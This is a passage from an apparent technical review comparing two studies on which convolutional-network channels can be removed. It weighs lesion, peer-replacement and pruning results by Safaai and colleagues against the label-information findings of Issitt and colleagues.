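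where $I_X$ is input capture and $I_T$ is task information. The first direction favours inputs that vary strongly. The second favours inputs that vary with the margin, after subtracting the part that only adds variance. If the inputs that vary most aren't the ones that track the margin, a training step can change one score and barely affect the other. In the trained ResNet-18s, the two directions were close to perpendicular, but the weight updates were also nearly perpendicular to both for most of training. The model explains how the scores can separate, and it doesn't establish that training pursues either of them.

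Input capture also depends on the scale of a filter's weights, which doesn't affect the network's output if batch normalisation cancels it. When Safaai and colleagues rescaled filters in this way, the network gave the same answer on 99.9% of images, but the new ranking of filters by weight size correlated only weakly with the original (Kendall's tau = 0.142). Peer overlap and task information are based on correlations, so rescaling a filter doesn't affect them.

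### Removing 2,720 channels one at a time

To test whether the local axis predicts damage, Safaai and colleagues removed 2,720 channels one by one, without fine-tuning, and recorded how much the loss rose. They sampled about 60 channels at each of three depths in all 15 networks.

Most of these lesions had almost no effect. Only 1,069 channels, or 39%, raised the loss by more than 0.001 when lesioned. Safaai and colleagues treat these lesions as nontrivial, though the threshold is tiny next to the loss of 4.6 from guessing among a hundred classes.

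They then repeated each lesion but filled the gap with a substitute. On separate images, they fitted a weighted sum of eight peers to imitate the missing channel, and they inserted this imitation in its place. Recovery is the share of the damage that the substitute undoes:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\Delta L_{\text{lesion}}-\Delta L_{\text{replaced}}}{\Delta L_{\text{lesion}}}.$$

If a lesion raises the loss by 0.010 and the substitute reduces that rise to 0.003, recovery is 70%. Among the nontrivial lesions, the substitute helped in 84.3% of cases, and median recovery was 68.7%.

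The central comparison is between channels with similar task information. Within such groups, the better the peers could reconstruct a channel, the more of the damage they recovered. The rank correlations with recovery were:

| Predictor | All nontrivial lesions | Channels with similar task information |
|---|---|---|
| Peer R² | 0.423 | 0.218 |
| Task information | 0.225 | −0.004 |
| Input capture | not reported | 0.006 |

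The value of 0.218 has a 95% interval of 0.152 to 0.282, so peer reconstruction has some relation to recovery that task information doesn't explain.

The −0.004 for task information is much less informative. Grouping channels by task information removes most of its variation, so it can't predict much within a group. The left column gives a fairer comparison. There, task information correlates positively with recovery and predicts it about half as strongly as peer R² does. Peers tended to recover more of the damage when the missing channel was more relevant to the task, as one would expect if relevant channels often overlap. The within-group test was fairer to input capture, which the grouping did not hold fixed, and input capture still predicted nothing.

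### Recovery is not the same as damage

Some correlation between peer R² and recovery follows from how Safaai and colleagues define them. Peer R² measures how closely the substitute resembles the original channel, and recovery measures how well the network performs with that substitute. A perfect substitute would give 100% recovery whatever the channel did. The correlation is well below 1 partly because a substitute can miss the small part of the variation that the network uses, or reproduce only that part.

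If the lesions set channels to zero, part of the 68.7% recovery could come from restoring each channel's average level rather than from its peers. When the peers can't reproduce any of a channel's variation and the fit includes a constant, the best-fitting substitute is the channel's average. Inserting that average is mean ablation, which often does less damage than zeroing. The paper doesn't specify what value a lesion inserts, or whether it inserts it before or after batch normalisation, and it doesn't report mean ablation for comparison.

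Replacement shows that the layer still holds much of what the network took from the missing channel, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. But the experimenter has to calculate that sum and insert it. In the example of identical channels with the −1.5 readout, the surviving copy is a perfect substitute, so replacement gives 100% recovery, but a plain knockout with frozen weights halves accuracy.

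The results for damage itself are much weaker. Low input capture had a rank correlation of 0.125 with low damage. Adding a score for compact peer support, which is high when a few peers explain most of a channel, raised the correlation to 0.171. If the scores and the damage roughly followed bell curves, the combined ranking would put about 56% of pairs of channels in the right order, compared with 50% by chance.

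Safaai and colleagues found a similar result in a much larger set of 130,400 channel measurements. When they paired channels with the same input capture, the channel with more peer overlap did less damage in 55.3% of pairs. The p-value was below $10^{-100}$, mainly because there were so many channels. Within layers, weight size alone explained 2.5% of the variance in damage, and input capture and peer overlap together explained 3.8%, so these scores are of little use for deciding whether the network needs a particular channel.

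The text gives no correlation between task information and damage. The lesions therefore show that peer support slightly improves a prediction based on input capture, but they do not show that it predicts the damage from a single lesion better than relevance does.

Training a network to have less overlap might give a stronger test. Safaai and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 with a penalty on peer overlap, which lowered the overlap by 67% and left accuracy at about 77%. If channels are dispensable because they overlap with their peers, removing a single channel should do more damage in this network than in an ordinary one, but they report no lesions on it.

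### Pruning, with fine-tuning afterwards

The larger differences come from pruning. For each ranking, Safaai and colleagues removed between 10% and 95% of a network's channels, fine-tuned the rest for up to 200 batches, and measured accuracy. They plotted retained accuracy against the share of computation saved and compared the areas under the curves. A one-point gap in area means that retained accuracy differs by roughly one point on average.

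The best ranking from the local axis beat the best ranking from the target axis by 8.0 points in ResNet-18 (95% interval 5.7–10.4), 6.6 in VGG-16 (4.9–8.6) and 10.1 in MobileNetV2 (9.3–11.0). The local axis also did better in all 11 further combinations of network and dataset, by 8.0 points on average. When the local method was chosen using other training runs, it still beat the best target-axis ranking in 52 of 53 held-out runs, so picking the best local method after the fact doesn't explain the advantage.

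The information used to build the rankings matters more. In ResNet-18 and VGG-16, the winning local method also used gradients to help decide how much to remove from different parts of the network, and loss gradients carry information about the task. A simpler method based on input capture led the best target-axis ranking by only 1.9 points in ResNet-18, 4.9 in VGG-16 and 10.0 in MobileNetV2.

VGG-16 is also an exception to any general claim for the local axis, because ranking channels by weight magnitude beat the best local method there by 9.7 points. An additional comparison, over a slightly narrower range of pruning, included random removal:

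| Ranking | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best local axis | 66.9 | 48.3 | 42.0 |
| Best target axis | 60.6 | 44.8 | 34.6 |
| Weight magnitude | 39.3 | 56.3 | 31.3 |
| Random | 61.4 | 52.3 | 28.5 |

Random removal did at least as well as the best target-axis ranking in two of the three networks, and in VGG-16 it also beat the best local ranking. In ResNet-18 it beat weight magnitude by 22 points. A gap that large probably has some cause beyond poor estimates of single channels' importance.

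The likely cause is how the rankings spread the removals across layers. Safaai and colleagues applied one threshold to the whole network, which can remove nearly all of a layer where scores run low, while random removal takes about the same share from every layer. Amjad and colleagues had the same problem when they ranked units across layers. The gap between the local and target axes may therefore come partly from differences in how well their scores compare between layers. A separate test removed equal shares from every layer, but it covered only weight magnitude, input capture, peer overlap and mixtures of these, so it doesn't show whether the local axis would still beat the target axis.

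In that test, lowering the scores of channels with high peer overlap helped only mildly in ResNet-18 and VGG-16. Much of the local axis's success in pruning therefore seems to come from input capture, which did not predict recovery in the lesion experiment. CHIP, a pruning method that ranks channels by how independent they are of the others, did worst in both networks, with 13.0 and 10.8 points, so measuring overlap between channels is not enough to prune well.

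Fine-tuning makes all of these results weaker evidence about a frozen network, because the next layer can learn to use the surviving channels instead. A good pruning score may select channels that the network can quickly learn to do without, even if it depended on them before pruning. Safaai and colleagues don't report accuracy before fine-tuning.

The gap between rankings can also depend on the length of fine-tuning. With half the channels of a ResNet-50 removed, one of their methods reached 21.5% accuracy after 50 batches and 45.9% after 200, and its lead over weight magnitude grew from about 13 points to 23. The lead might shrink after much longer fine-tuning, because Mittal and colleagues found only modest differences between rankings after fuller retraining.

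### Why the January and May results can both hold

Issitt and colleagues conclude that the network needs its high-information channels, and Safaai and colleagues conclude that relevance is a poor guide to what one can remove. The two conclusions sound opposed, but the experiments differ in nearly every respect:

| | Issitt and colleagues | Safaai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to what | Class label | Margin of the correct class |
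| Estimator | Histogram with 20 bins | Gaussian formula |
| Where they read VGG-16's channels | After ReLU | Before batch normalisation |
| What they removed | Groups, by information mass | Single channels, or many followed by fine-tuning |
| What they measured | Accuracy | Loss for lesions, accuracy for pruning |
| Images | Imagenette2, ten classes | CIFAR-100, a hundred classes |
| Comparison | Random and bottom-ranked sets | Channels with similar scores, or rival rankings |

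The difference in target alone could explain much of the disagreement. Rankings by margin and by label were almost unrelated in the May networks, so evidence against margin-based rankings doesn't apply to label-based ones.

Where they read the channels matters because ReLU discards part of the signal. Suppose a channel is below zero on every image after batch normalisation. ReLU sets it to zero, so it carries no label information and removing it does no damage. Before batch normalisation, the same channel may vary with the margin and have no good substitute among its peers, so it would look relevant and hard to replace even though no later layer receives its signal. If the May networks contain many such channels, the relation between each score and the damage would be weaker.

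Whether channels are removed singly or in groups probably matters most, because a single lesion leaves any duplicates in place. Most of the May lesions barely changed the loss. The 2018 results for label information split similarly between single removals (Morcos and colleagues) and cumulative ones (Amjad and colleagues), although those networks also differed in other ways.

The studies also measure harm differently. Removing channels can shrink the margin by which the network is right, which raises the loss without changing any answers. Accuracy can therefore stay flat through several removals, then fall quickly once the margins are gone. Imagenette2's ten dissimilar classes probably leave larger margins than CIFAR-100's hundred classes, which include several kinds of tree and fish.

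When Issitt and colleagues compared sets of channels with equal information mass, the network tolerated small removals better if the sets overlapped with other channels. Safaai and colleagues similarly argue from their lesions that, among equally relevant channels, those with good substitutes are easier to lose. Neither study ranked the same channels by both label information and peer R² and then knocked them out with frozen weights, so the evidence doesn't show which measure predicts the damage better.
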